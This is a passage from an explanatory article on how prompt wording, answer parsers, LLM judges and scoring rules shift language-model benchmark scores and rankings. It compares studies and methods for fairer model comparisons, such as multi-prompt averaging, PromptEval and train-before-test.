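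Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark by hand, under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA. Parsing errors can't explain the inconsistency in the other 27%, because people marked the answers. Small template effects could produce that figure, since one different result in 12 is enough to count a question as inconsistent. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing the result, 27% of questions would show at least one change.

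The students and the judge nearly always agreed in this check, which supports the judge's accuracy. But the check covers only one model per benchmark, so it can't show whether rankings are stable. For the multiple-choice questions, that model was Gemma 2, which varied least of the four open models on ARC-Challenge when the judge scored the answers.

### Different readers for the same text

Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B answers to the 1,319 GSM8K problems with three rules, and the choice of rule alone changed the score by almost 36 points. Taking the last number in the answer gave 90.4%, and taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation, gave 54.6% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

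Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, did the same with 36 models and 15 benchmarks, which shows what happens to rankings. They told every model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. A parser looked for that phrase, and a second program compared what followed with the correct answer. The researchers then compared these scores with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human raters on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212 ratings. They split each model's lost points into parse failures and matching errors, where the parser found an answer but the comparison went wrong:

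| Model and task | Parse failures, points | Matching errors, points | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | 17.6 places down |
| Qwen-3 4B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −2.7 | 3.5 up |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | −0.1 | +0.2 | 4.7 up |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | 13.3 down |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | 2.1 down |

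Qwen-3 32B almost always used the required phrase, but exact-match scoring lowered its score by 23 points. This kind of scoring would reject "B, carbon dioxide" if the answer key contained only "B". The much smaller Qwen-3 4B lost 3 points. Llama-3 70B had a different problem on mathematics, where the parser usually found no answer in the required form.

The last row shows why a bad scoring rule doesn't always produce a bad ranking. Gemma-3 27B lost nearly 29 points when it had to answer from a passage, but fell only two places because most other models lost a lot too. All the models received the same prompts, so the experiment shows how the scoring rule changes a ranking but not how it interacts with a change of prompt. The result fits Parupudi's finding that the scoring method mattered more than the prompt format or the order of the options.

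Some parsers contain mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for mathematics problems in several languages that treated every full stop as a decimal point and dropped the zeros after it. It would read the German "1.000", which means one thousand, as 1. A model that writes numbers in the English style would avoid the error without being any better at arithmetic.

Better parsing doesn't always change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that an improved parser left rankings on a set of Korean questions nearly unchanged. The researchers then inspected 160 outputs that the new parser still couldn't read and found a valid answer in only two, so most of the remaining failures came from the models rather than the parser.

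### The parser in the AG News experiment

Dwivedi and Soni also published the scores that Llama 3.3 70B received from their original parser, before they replaced it. The new parser found a topic in at least 98% of the model's outputs:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse failures, old parser, % | 19.5 | 40.0 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| F1, old parser | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
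| F1, new parser | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Rank among five models, old parser | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank among five models, new parser | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The new parser triples the model's score with five demonstrations and moves it from fourth place to first with none. Under both parsers, the model and Llama 3.1 8B switch order between zero and two demonstrations.

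The paper's explanation for the difference doesn't hold up. It gives a long sentence ending in "I would classify this as: **World**" as an example of an output the old parser couldn't handle. But the old parser, as printed in the paper, accepts any output containing a topic's name, so it would have accepted this one. The example is also 20 words long, with the topic last, so the study's 20-token limit would probably have cut off the topic, leaving neither parser able to find it.

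The mismatch goes beyond one example. Any output in which the new parser finds World, Sports or Business contains that word, so the old parser, as printed in the paper, would have found a topic there too. It could have failed only on variants of the fourth label, such as "Science & Technology". Only about a quarter of the articles belonged to that topic, yet the old parser reportedly failed on three quarters of the outputs. Either the original run used stricter code than the printed version, or the two parsers received different outputs. The jump from 0.256 to 0.785 is therefore not reliable evidence of how much a parser alone can distort a score.

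The new parser can also make mistakes, because the first topic named in an output isn't always the model's answer. Even with a parse-failure rate of zero, the parser may have picked the wrong answer from some outputs. The model's drop to 0.635 with two demonstrations is probably a real change in its answers, but someone would have to read a sample of the outputs to confirm it.

### Judges have prompts too

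An LLM judge has a prompt of its own, so replacing a parser with a judge could simply move the sensitivity from one model to another. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, raise this point in reply to Hua and colleagues. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, giving each judge two instructions that differed only in wording. Since a judge may also disagree with itself when the wording stays the same, they measured the effect of rewording as a difference:

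effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording

Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the threshold the researchers had set for a practically important effect. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one of its supposedly equivalent instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less stable than it was.

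Unstable verdicts matter for a comparison only if they affect some models more than others. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by ranking four models under five wordings of each judge prompt, with 100 samples per task:

| Task for the judge | Average Kendall's tau | Comparisons in which model positions changed, % |
|---|---|---|
| General quality, DailyDialog conversations | 1.00 | 0 |
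| General quality, persona conversations | 0.80 | 10 |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10 |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40 |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3 |

The first two rows use the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, and only the first shows a perfectly stable ranking. On SQuAD v2, which asks questions about short passages, a tau of 0.18 means about 2.5 of the six pairs of models changed order on average. GPT-4o ranged from first place to third, and a Qwen model from first to last.

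Surprisingly, the judge had the most trouble ranking models on SQuAD v2 correctness, a task with a known correct answer. The same study measured how well a judge's individual verdicts agreed across wordings, and this task was one of only two cases that met the usual standard for acceptable agreement. The four models were probably so close that a few changed verdicts out of 100 reordered them. The gaps between the models would settle the question, but the table of rankings doesn't include them.

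Other results on individual verdicts are mixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judge prompts led to different majority verdicts on several items, but the test used only 10 questions. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), changing the judge's prompt left 275 of 299 verdicts (92%) the same. Agreement between different judges was lower, ranging from 77% to 90%.

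These problems are small for multiple-choice questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a Qwen-3 14B judge correctly judged 95% to 99% of multiple-choice answers, compared with 81% of answers on SQuAD v2, where the parser was right 72% of the time. Hua and colleagues repeated their ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the scores of six of the seven models moved by less than 0.2 points. The exception was Gemini, whose score varied four times as much across templates when Gemini was also the judge. The judges' own sensitivity therefore doesn't overturn the main result on multiple choice, but it is a serious concern for ratings and open-ended answers.

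### Misreading, format failure and changed answers

Changing the prompt can lower a model's score in three ways. In a *misreading*, the model gives a correct answer in the requested form, but the scoring rule marks it wrong. In a *format failure*, the model doesn't give its answer in the requested form, whether or not a person could find the answer in the text. In a *changed answer*, the model gives a different answer that a careful human reader would also mark differently.

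The invented models from the beginning show why the distinction matters. Model A's score falls from 80 to 60 between two configurations while model B's rises from 70 to 72. Suppose someone reads A's 100 outputs in the second configuration and finds 6 misread answers and 10 correct answers in the wrong format, and that B has neither problem.

| Second configuration | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
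| Original scores | 60 | 72 | B by 12 |
| After correcting misreadings | 66 | 72 | B by 6 |
| After also accepting other formats | 76 | 72 | A by 4 |

Only 4 points of A's 20-point drop come from changed answers. The ranking has reversed only if format failures should count as errors.

Misreading seems to explain most of the extreme multiple-choice results, including Gemma 2's fall to guessing and Qwen-3 32B's loss of 18 places. Format failure explains most of Llama-3 70B's loss on mathematics, although some of those outputs may have missed the required phrase only slightly. Changed answers have smaller effects, often about a point of accuracy on easy questions, but they can reorder models with similar scores. They are also the most natural explanation when a new date in the system prompt makes a model's programs start failing their tests. State-space models that keep up in cloze format but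 guess when they must choose a letter are a borderline case, because matching an answer to its letter is both a format requirement and a skill.

Few studies of prompts publish enough detail to separate the three. Parse-failure rates help, but they don't count misread answers, and a failure isn't always the model's fault, because the tester's token limit can cut the model off before it answers. Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model scored 8.4%, because its reasoning used up the tokens before it could answer.

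Researchers disagree about whether format failures should count. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts them as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it shouldn't affect scores for knowledge, mathematics or reading. Excluding format failures is better for most benchmarks, since readers take a score on a science test as a measure of science. They should count when another program has to use the output, because even a correct answer is useless if the program can't read it. Format failures are also easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tracked them separately in a test of long calculations, found that they became negligible once the models reasoned before answering.

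## Ways to compare models when the ranking depends on the prompt

Correcting the scoring removes many false reversals, but some models really do answer better under one prompt and worse under another. The question of which model is better then has more than one correct answer, because it can mean several things. If s(m,c) is the score of model m in configuration c, testers can compare any of these:

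| Question | Score to compare |
|---|---|
| Which model is better under one shared prompt? | s(m,c) for a single fixed c |
| Which is better on average over the prompts people use? | Σ w(c) · s(m,c), where w(c) is the share of use that c gets |
| Which is better when each has its best prompt? | the highest s(m,c) for each model |
| Which is better when each has its worst prompt? | the lowest s(m,c) for each model |

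The experiment by Dwivedi and Soni on news topics shows how much the choice matters. The next table ranks their five models in all four ways by F1 score, treating the six example counts as the configurations:

| Rank | Zero-shot | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama 3.3 70B, 0.907 | Gemini, 0.905 | Gemini, 0.922 | Gemini, 0.886 |
| 2 | Gemini, 0.886 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.867 | Llama 3.3 70B, 0.907 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.825 |
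| 3 | Llama 4 Scout, 0.877 | Llama 3.3 70B, 0.763 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.897 | Llama 4 Scout, 0.695 |
| 4 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.845 | Llama 4 Scout, 0.756 | Llama 4 Scout, 0.877 | Llama 3.3 70B, 0.635 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.525 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.748 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.866 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.525 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks first in the zero-shot column, but chance could explain its lead. Gemini ranks first in the other three columns, where the 70B model comes third, second and fourth. Llama 3.1 8B is last in every column, but it trails the 70B model by 0.38 in the first column and by less than 0.02 in the second.

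The average column weights each example count equally, which is unlikely to match how any real group of users writes prompts. If the prompts that contain examples are spread evenly over the five nonzero counts, Llama 3.3 70B overtakes GPT-4o-mini once zero-shot prompts make up about 70% of use, and overtakes Gemini at about 90%. Because the weights can change the ranking, an average should be reported with its weights.

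The best and worst scores also depend on how many prompts the testers try, so comparing models on those two columns is fair only if the testers put equal effort into finding prompts for every model. For example, a company can't answer any of the four questions by trying 20 prompts on its own model and one on a rival's.

### Each model at its best

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. The first was the usual zero-shot prompt of Stanford's HELM program, without chain of thought. The second put HELM's instruction into a template from DSPy, a program for building prompts, and the third asked for step-by-step reasoning as well. The last two also searched for good demonstrations, using separate training questions, and one of them searched for a better instruction too.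 Some of the results:

| Score, % | HELM prompt | DSPy template | With reasoning | Searched examples | Searched examples and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedCalc-Bench* | | | | | |
| o3 Mini | 34.0 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 20.6 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.7 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 22.7 | 21.5 |
| *GSM8K* | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 | 77.3 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
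| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 | 84.1 | 88.7 | 91.9 | 90.7 |

On MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini leads Claude by 13 points under HELM's prompt, but the lead disappears when the models are prompted to reason. O3 Mini is a reasoning model, so it probably works through the calculation with either prompt, and its score hardly changes. Claude, which was run without its reasoning mode, gains almost 15 points. Claude's best score is 0.6 points higher than o3 Mini's, or six questions in 1,000, which is a tie. The prompt affects the two models differently but doesn't reverse their order.

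The paper reports that rankings shift on five of the seven benchmarks when each model gets its best method. By a count from the published tables, 13 of the 105 pairs of models change order. Claude replaces o3 Mini in first place on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MedCalc-Bench, but its leads of 2.2 and 0.6 points are smaller than their margins of error of about 4 points.

Only one of the 13 pairs has gaps larger than their unpaired 95% margins in both directions. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads Qwen3 4B by 3.8 points on GSM8K under HELM's prompt, but trails it by 7.7 when each model uses its best prompt. Qwen also leads under each of the other four methods, including the one that changes only the template, so picking the best result doesn't explain its lead. Gemini's lead under HELM's prompt is less certain because it barely exceeds its 3.4-point margin and was found by searching 105 pairs.

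The demonstrations came from training questions, but each model's best method was chosen using the test scores, which slightly inflates every model's result. If five methods are equally good, the highest of their scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above their mean. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions that is less than 2 points, and it should be even less here because all the methods used the same questions. The average gain over HELM's prompt was 6 points, so most of it is real.

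Nearly all of that gain came from chain of thought. Averaged over models and benchmarks, HELM's prompt scored 60.5%, the DSPy template 61.4%, the template with reasoning 66.2%, and the prompts from the two searches about 66.3%. The template with reasoning was 164 tokens longer than HELM's prompt, mostly because of the template itself, while the searched prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer. Aali and colleagues also removed the reasoning from three prompts while keeping their instructions and demonstrations. On MedCalc-Bench, this lowered GPT-4o's average from 26.8% to 19.9% and Qwen3 4B's from 21.7% to 8.7%. Scores also varied more between prompts without reasoning. For models like these, a shared prompt that asks for reasoning compares each model at close to its best, with far fewer added tokens than a searched prompt.

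A search can also make a prompt worse. The more elaborate of the two searches lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%. It had only 35 questions for building prompts on that benchmark and 35 for choosing among them. The "best" prompt in such a comparison is the best one that a particular search found.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how uncertain the choice of the best prompt is. They gave three small models 20 prompts each on GSM8K and MMLU, and repeated the comparison on five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, the five samples produced between three and five different winners. The order of the 20 prompts was more stable, with an average Spearman's rho of 0.60 to 0.91, because the same prompts did poorly in most samples. Picking the wrong winner from several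 good prompts makes little difference to the score. But the winner's score on the questions used to choose it is too high, so testers should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest value of

average score − z · σ/√K

where σ is the standard deviation of its scores over K samples and z sets the penalty for unsteadiness. They report that on GSM8K this always did at least as well as choosing by the average. Their own table contradicts this. Across all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the penalty improved the score on an unseen sample in six, lowered it in four and made no difference in eight. With five samples per combination, that isn't evidence of a benefit.

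### When one party picks the prompts

*Embedding models* turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find texts with a similar meaning. Many now accept an instruction that describes the task. MTEB, a popular leaderboard for embedding models, uses one instruction per task and lets developers supply their own. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six such models on 11 tasks with about 40 instructions each. The instructions were written by language models and checked by hand.

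Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then calculated how much the choice of instructions could change the ranking. If someone gave one model the best instruction on each task and every other model the worst, any of the six models could come first, including bge-small, which normally comes last. They call this an upper bound because no leaderboard lets one contributor set the prompts for every model. A team could do this in a company announcement or a paper, where it runs all the models itself.

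In a milder version, one developer chose the best instructions for its own model while the rivals kept their defaults, and bge-large moved from fifth place to third. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since it is natural to report the prompt that worked best during development. Consistent with this explanation, most of the models' published scores were above the median over the 40 instructions. Some of the bge models' published scores were unusually low, however, so the default doesn't always favor the model it comes with. The six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may depend less on the wording.

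### A format for each question

Another way to look for a model's best is to vary the answer format. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared lettered options with cloze scoring on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The better format depended mostly on the task, and nearly all the models agreed about it:

| Average accuracy, % | Lettered options | Cloze |
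|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |

HellaSwag and PIQA test whether a model can pick the most natural continuation of a text, which is what models learned to produce in training. Many MMLU questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make sense only beside their options. If the same format suits every model on a given task, a tester can use it for all of them without favoring any. This wouldn't work for every design, since the early state-space models matched a transformer on MMLU only in cloze format.

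Lee and colleagues chose a format for each question. They trained a small classifier on examples of which format had worked for a model, then used it to choose the format for new questions. Compared with using the better format throughout, this raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande (a test of what a pronoun or blank refers to) and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU. Choosing formats by human rules lowered scores on almost every task. They conclude that fixed formats often underestimate what models can do.

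The gains are probably inflated. According to the paper, the classifier receives the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If that means the correct answer, the classifier can use it to pick whichever format is likely to produce that answer. Qwen3 0.6B scores 52.9% on WinoGrande in its better format, where guessing gives 50%, but 81.2% when the classifier chooses the format. Two independent guesses between two options include at least one correct answer 75% of the time, so a classifier given the correct answer could raise a near-chance score to about that level. The classifier also puts this model 10 points ahead of Qwen3 8B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. Such scores shouldn't be used to compare models until someone repeats the experiment without the answer's index.

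### The average over many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, were among the first to argue for evaluating models on many prompts. They collected 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks, with many paraphrases of each instruction, and found that both scores and rankings varied widely across paraphrases. They recommend averaging scores over a large set of prompts for developers who want to know how robust a model is, and comparing each model's score on its best prompt for those choosing a model to build a product on.

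The obvious objection is the cost. Running 100 prompts on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million answers per model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, showed how to estimate the same scores from a small part of this grid. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a formula from educational testing, where it describes students and exam questions:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

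Here θ measures how well a prompt works for the model, and β is the difficulty of the question. With a prompt of θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 50% chance with β = 1. With a weaker prompt of θ = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%.

The tester first runs a random selection of prompt and question pairs, balanced so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often. Fitting the formula to these results gives a θ for each prompt and a β for each question. The estimated score of a prompt is then

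(right answers observed + predicted probabilities for the questions not run) / number of questions

Every result helps to estimate many scores, because an answer under one prompt helps show how hard the question is under all of them. The method can also use features of the prompts, such as line breaks and colons, so that results from one prompt improve the estimates for similar ones. Maia Polo and colleagues compared the estimates with full grids of results and found that they were accurate with only as many answers as two to four ordinary runs produce. On MMLU that would be 28,000 to 56,000 answers, instead of 1.4 million for the full grid.

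The formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every question, and that the hardest question under one prompt is the hardest under every prompt. Sadrieh's results suggest that this is often wrong, because the best phrasing varies from question to question. Its predictions for single questions will then be poor, but many of the errors cancel in a prompt's overall score. Testers fit the formula separately for each model, so it doesn't assume that the same prompts suit every model.

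PromptEval estimates a score for every prompt, so testers can use it to answer more than one of the four questions. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user without that skill might get. These quantiles are better than the highest and lowest scores for comparing models, because they don't keep moving apart as testers add prompts of the same kind. Estimating extreme quantiles takes more data than estimating the median, for which 200 answers per task were usually enough.

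The researchers also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Llama 3 70B came first with every template when they averaged scores over the 57 subjects. Within a single subject, most models scored about 10 points higher on average with their best template than with their worst. Which templates worked well differed between models, so no single template is a neutral choice for all of them.

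### Spending a fixed budget

If testers need only the average and not the quantiles, there is a simpler method. They can assign a randomly chosen prompt to each question and give every model the same pairs. This costs no more than an ordinary run. The precision of the comparison depends on how the gap between two models varies:

variance of the estimated gap ≈ V(question)/N + V(prompt)/P + V(rest)/(number of answers per model)

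V(question) is the variance of the gap across questions, V(prompt) is its variance across prompts, and N and P are the numbers of questions and prompts. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts, the 95% margin of error with one prompt is at least 5.9 points, no matter how many questions the test contains. With nine prompts, the part of the margin due to prompts falls to 2 points.

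*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* used the same reasoning to divide a budget on MMLU. In a trial run, differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, so the method added questions first and added prompts only after using all 200 available questions. Its 95% intervals contained the true value at least 97% of the time, while intervals that ignored the choice of prompt contained it only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets.

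Those proportions apply to a single model's accuracy. When two models are compared on the same questions, much of the effect of question difficulty cancels out. Prompts that help one model more than the other then account for a larger share of the remaining variation, so testers comparing models should usually add prompts earlier.

They can also give more attempts to some questions than to others. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI tests need a theory of capability, uses a rule from survey sampling:

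attempts for question i = B · σᵢ / Σσⱼ

The rule divides B attempts among the questions in proportion to σᵢ, which is how much the model's result on question i varies when its wording changes. Suppose there are 1,200 attempts for 200 questions, and σ is 0.5 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the rest. The questions with the higher σ get ten attempts each, and the others get two. Since σ is unknown at first, the tester estimates it from a few initial attempts, but this estimate can be wrong. For example, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time gives the same result on two independent attempts 68% of the time. The estimated σ would then be zero, and the rule would wrongly give the question no more attempts.

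With any of these methods, the evaluator still has to choose which prompts to include. Testing a model on a hundred paraphrases of one instruction gives a precise average score across paraphrases, but a customer who uses long prompts with examples would learn little from it.

### The same training for every model

Another approach is to fine-tune every model on the same examples of the task before testing it, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed. They argued that one family of models may look better than another only because its training included more material resembling the test. Fine-tuning also teaches each model what it would otherwise have to learn from demonstrations in the prompt.

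In the largest test of this idea, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then ranked the models on every benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed:

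| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | Tested as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning the models improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau before fine-tuning was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put 24% of model pairs in opposite orders on average. Fine-tuning halved this to 12%. This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from how well each model's earlier training prepared it for a particular test.

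Zhang and colleagues compared benchmarks and tested every model zero-shot, so their results don't show directly that fine-tuning removes the effect of the prompt. Fine-tuning should reduce ranking reversals caused by format, since a model handles a format better after training on it. Confirming this would require fine-tuning the models and then testing them under several prompts. A model trained on one format might also do worse in another.

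Rankings can agree across benchmarks without being useful. Sorting models by size, for example, would give the same ranking on every benchmark. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores, up from 70% before, and that factor rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The factor may be the general quality that developers want to measure, but fine-tuning may also hide real differences in what the models learned.

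The main objection is that the method ranks models that nobody has released. A company that wants to use a chatbot needs to know how it performs as sold. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say their method measures a model's potential and complements ordinary tests. It suits a developer choosing a base model to fine-tune, but outsiders can't apply it to commercial models whose owners don't allow fine-tuning.

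Giving models the same training still requires a choice of training data, which can also affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. That difference is as large as many of the prompt effects that the shared training is supposed to remove.

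Their alternative needs no training set. In the first stage, reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer teaches the model the form of the task. In the second, the model answers the benchmark's questions several times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Changing the initial question altered the result by less than a point. The models also scored nearly the same on questions left out of training as on those included, so they hadn't just memorized the test.

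Wang and Heckel applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter base model and to versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. But one version, trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

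They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The 27-point gap uses scores from different papers, so part of it may come from different harnesses. The preparation is also reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the kind of training that some of the fine-tuned versions had already received. The base model may have caught up because it got similar training, whether the effect is called familiarity or better reasoning.

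Equal training may also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game in which each developer decides how much to train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice. If everyone fine-tunes on the same data before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and the models are then ranked by their underlying quality. The proof concerns training for the test, but a developer who picks a favorable prompt has a similar motive.

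### Which comparison fits which use

A buyer should test models with the prompts and scoring that the product will use. If the buyer's staff will write and refine one prompt, the fair comparison is to refine the prompt equally for each model, then score the models on questions not used in the refinement. If thousands of customers will type their own requests, the average score across prompts matters more, as does the 5% quantile if bad answers would cause serious problems. Based on Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, a buyer using a single zero-shot prompt could reasonably choose Llama 3.3 70B, but one whose customers add examples should avoid it.

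A shared prompt is most useful for research that changes one thing about a model and keeps the rest fixed, as in the experiments on architecture. It is less suitable for comparing finished products from different companies, because the prompt may suit one product better. But when both models will receive the same fixed prompt in practice, a shared prompt is the right test, even if one model could do better with a different prompt.

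A test for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon, needs to measure the best performance anyone could get from the model. A score under one prompt is only a lower bound on this, and so is the highest score from a hundred prompts, apart from sampling error. Failure under a plain prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. For example, on MedCalc-Bench, which doesn't test dangerous capabilities, Qwen3 4B scored only 4.7% with HELM's prompt, but better prompts got almost five times as many right answers from the same model.

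If outsiders can download the weights, testers also have to consider what fine-tuning could add, as Wang and Heckel's base model illustrates. To claim that one model is safer than another, testers must search equally hard for the abilities of both, because otherwise the model they understand less well will look safer.

For agents, the program around the model works much like the prompt, and it also controls which tools the model can use, how often it can retry and when it must stop. Changing only this program can raise a score considerably, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. A buyer who will use each company's model inside that company's own program should compare the two packages as sold. To find out how much of the difference comes from the models, testers have to run every model in every program. Two of each are enough to calculate an interaction contrast. Agent tests often have few tasks because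 each takes a long time to run, so testers can detect only large interactions unless they pair the results by task or repeat each task.
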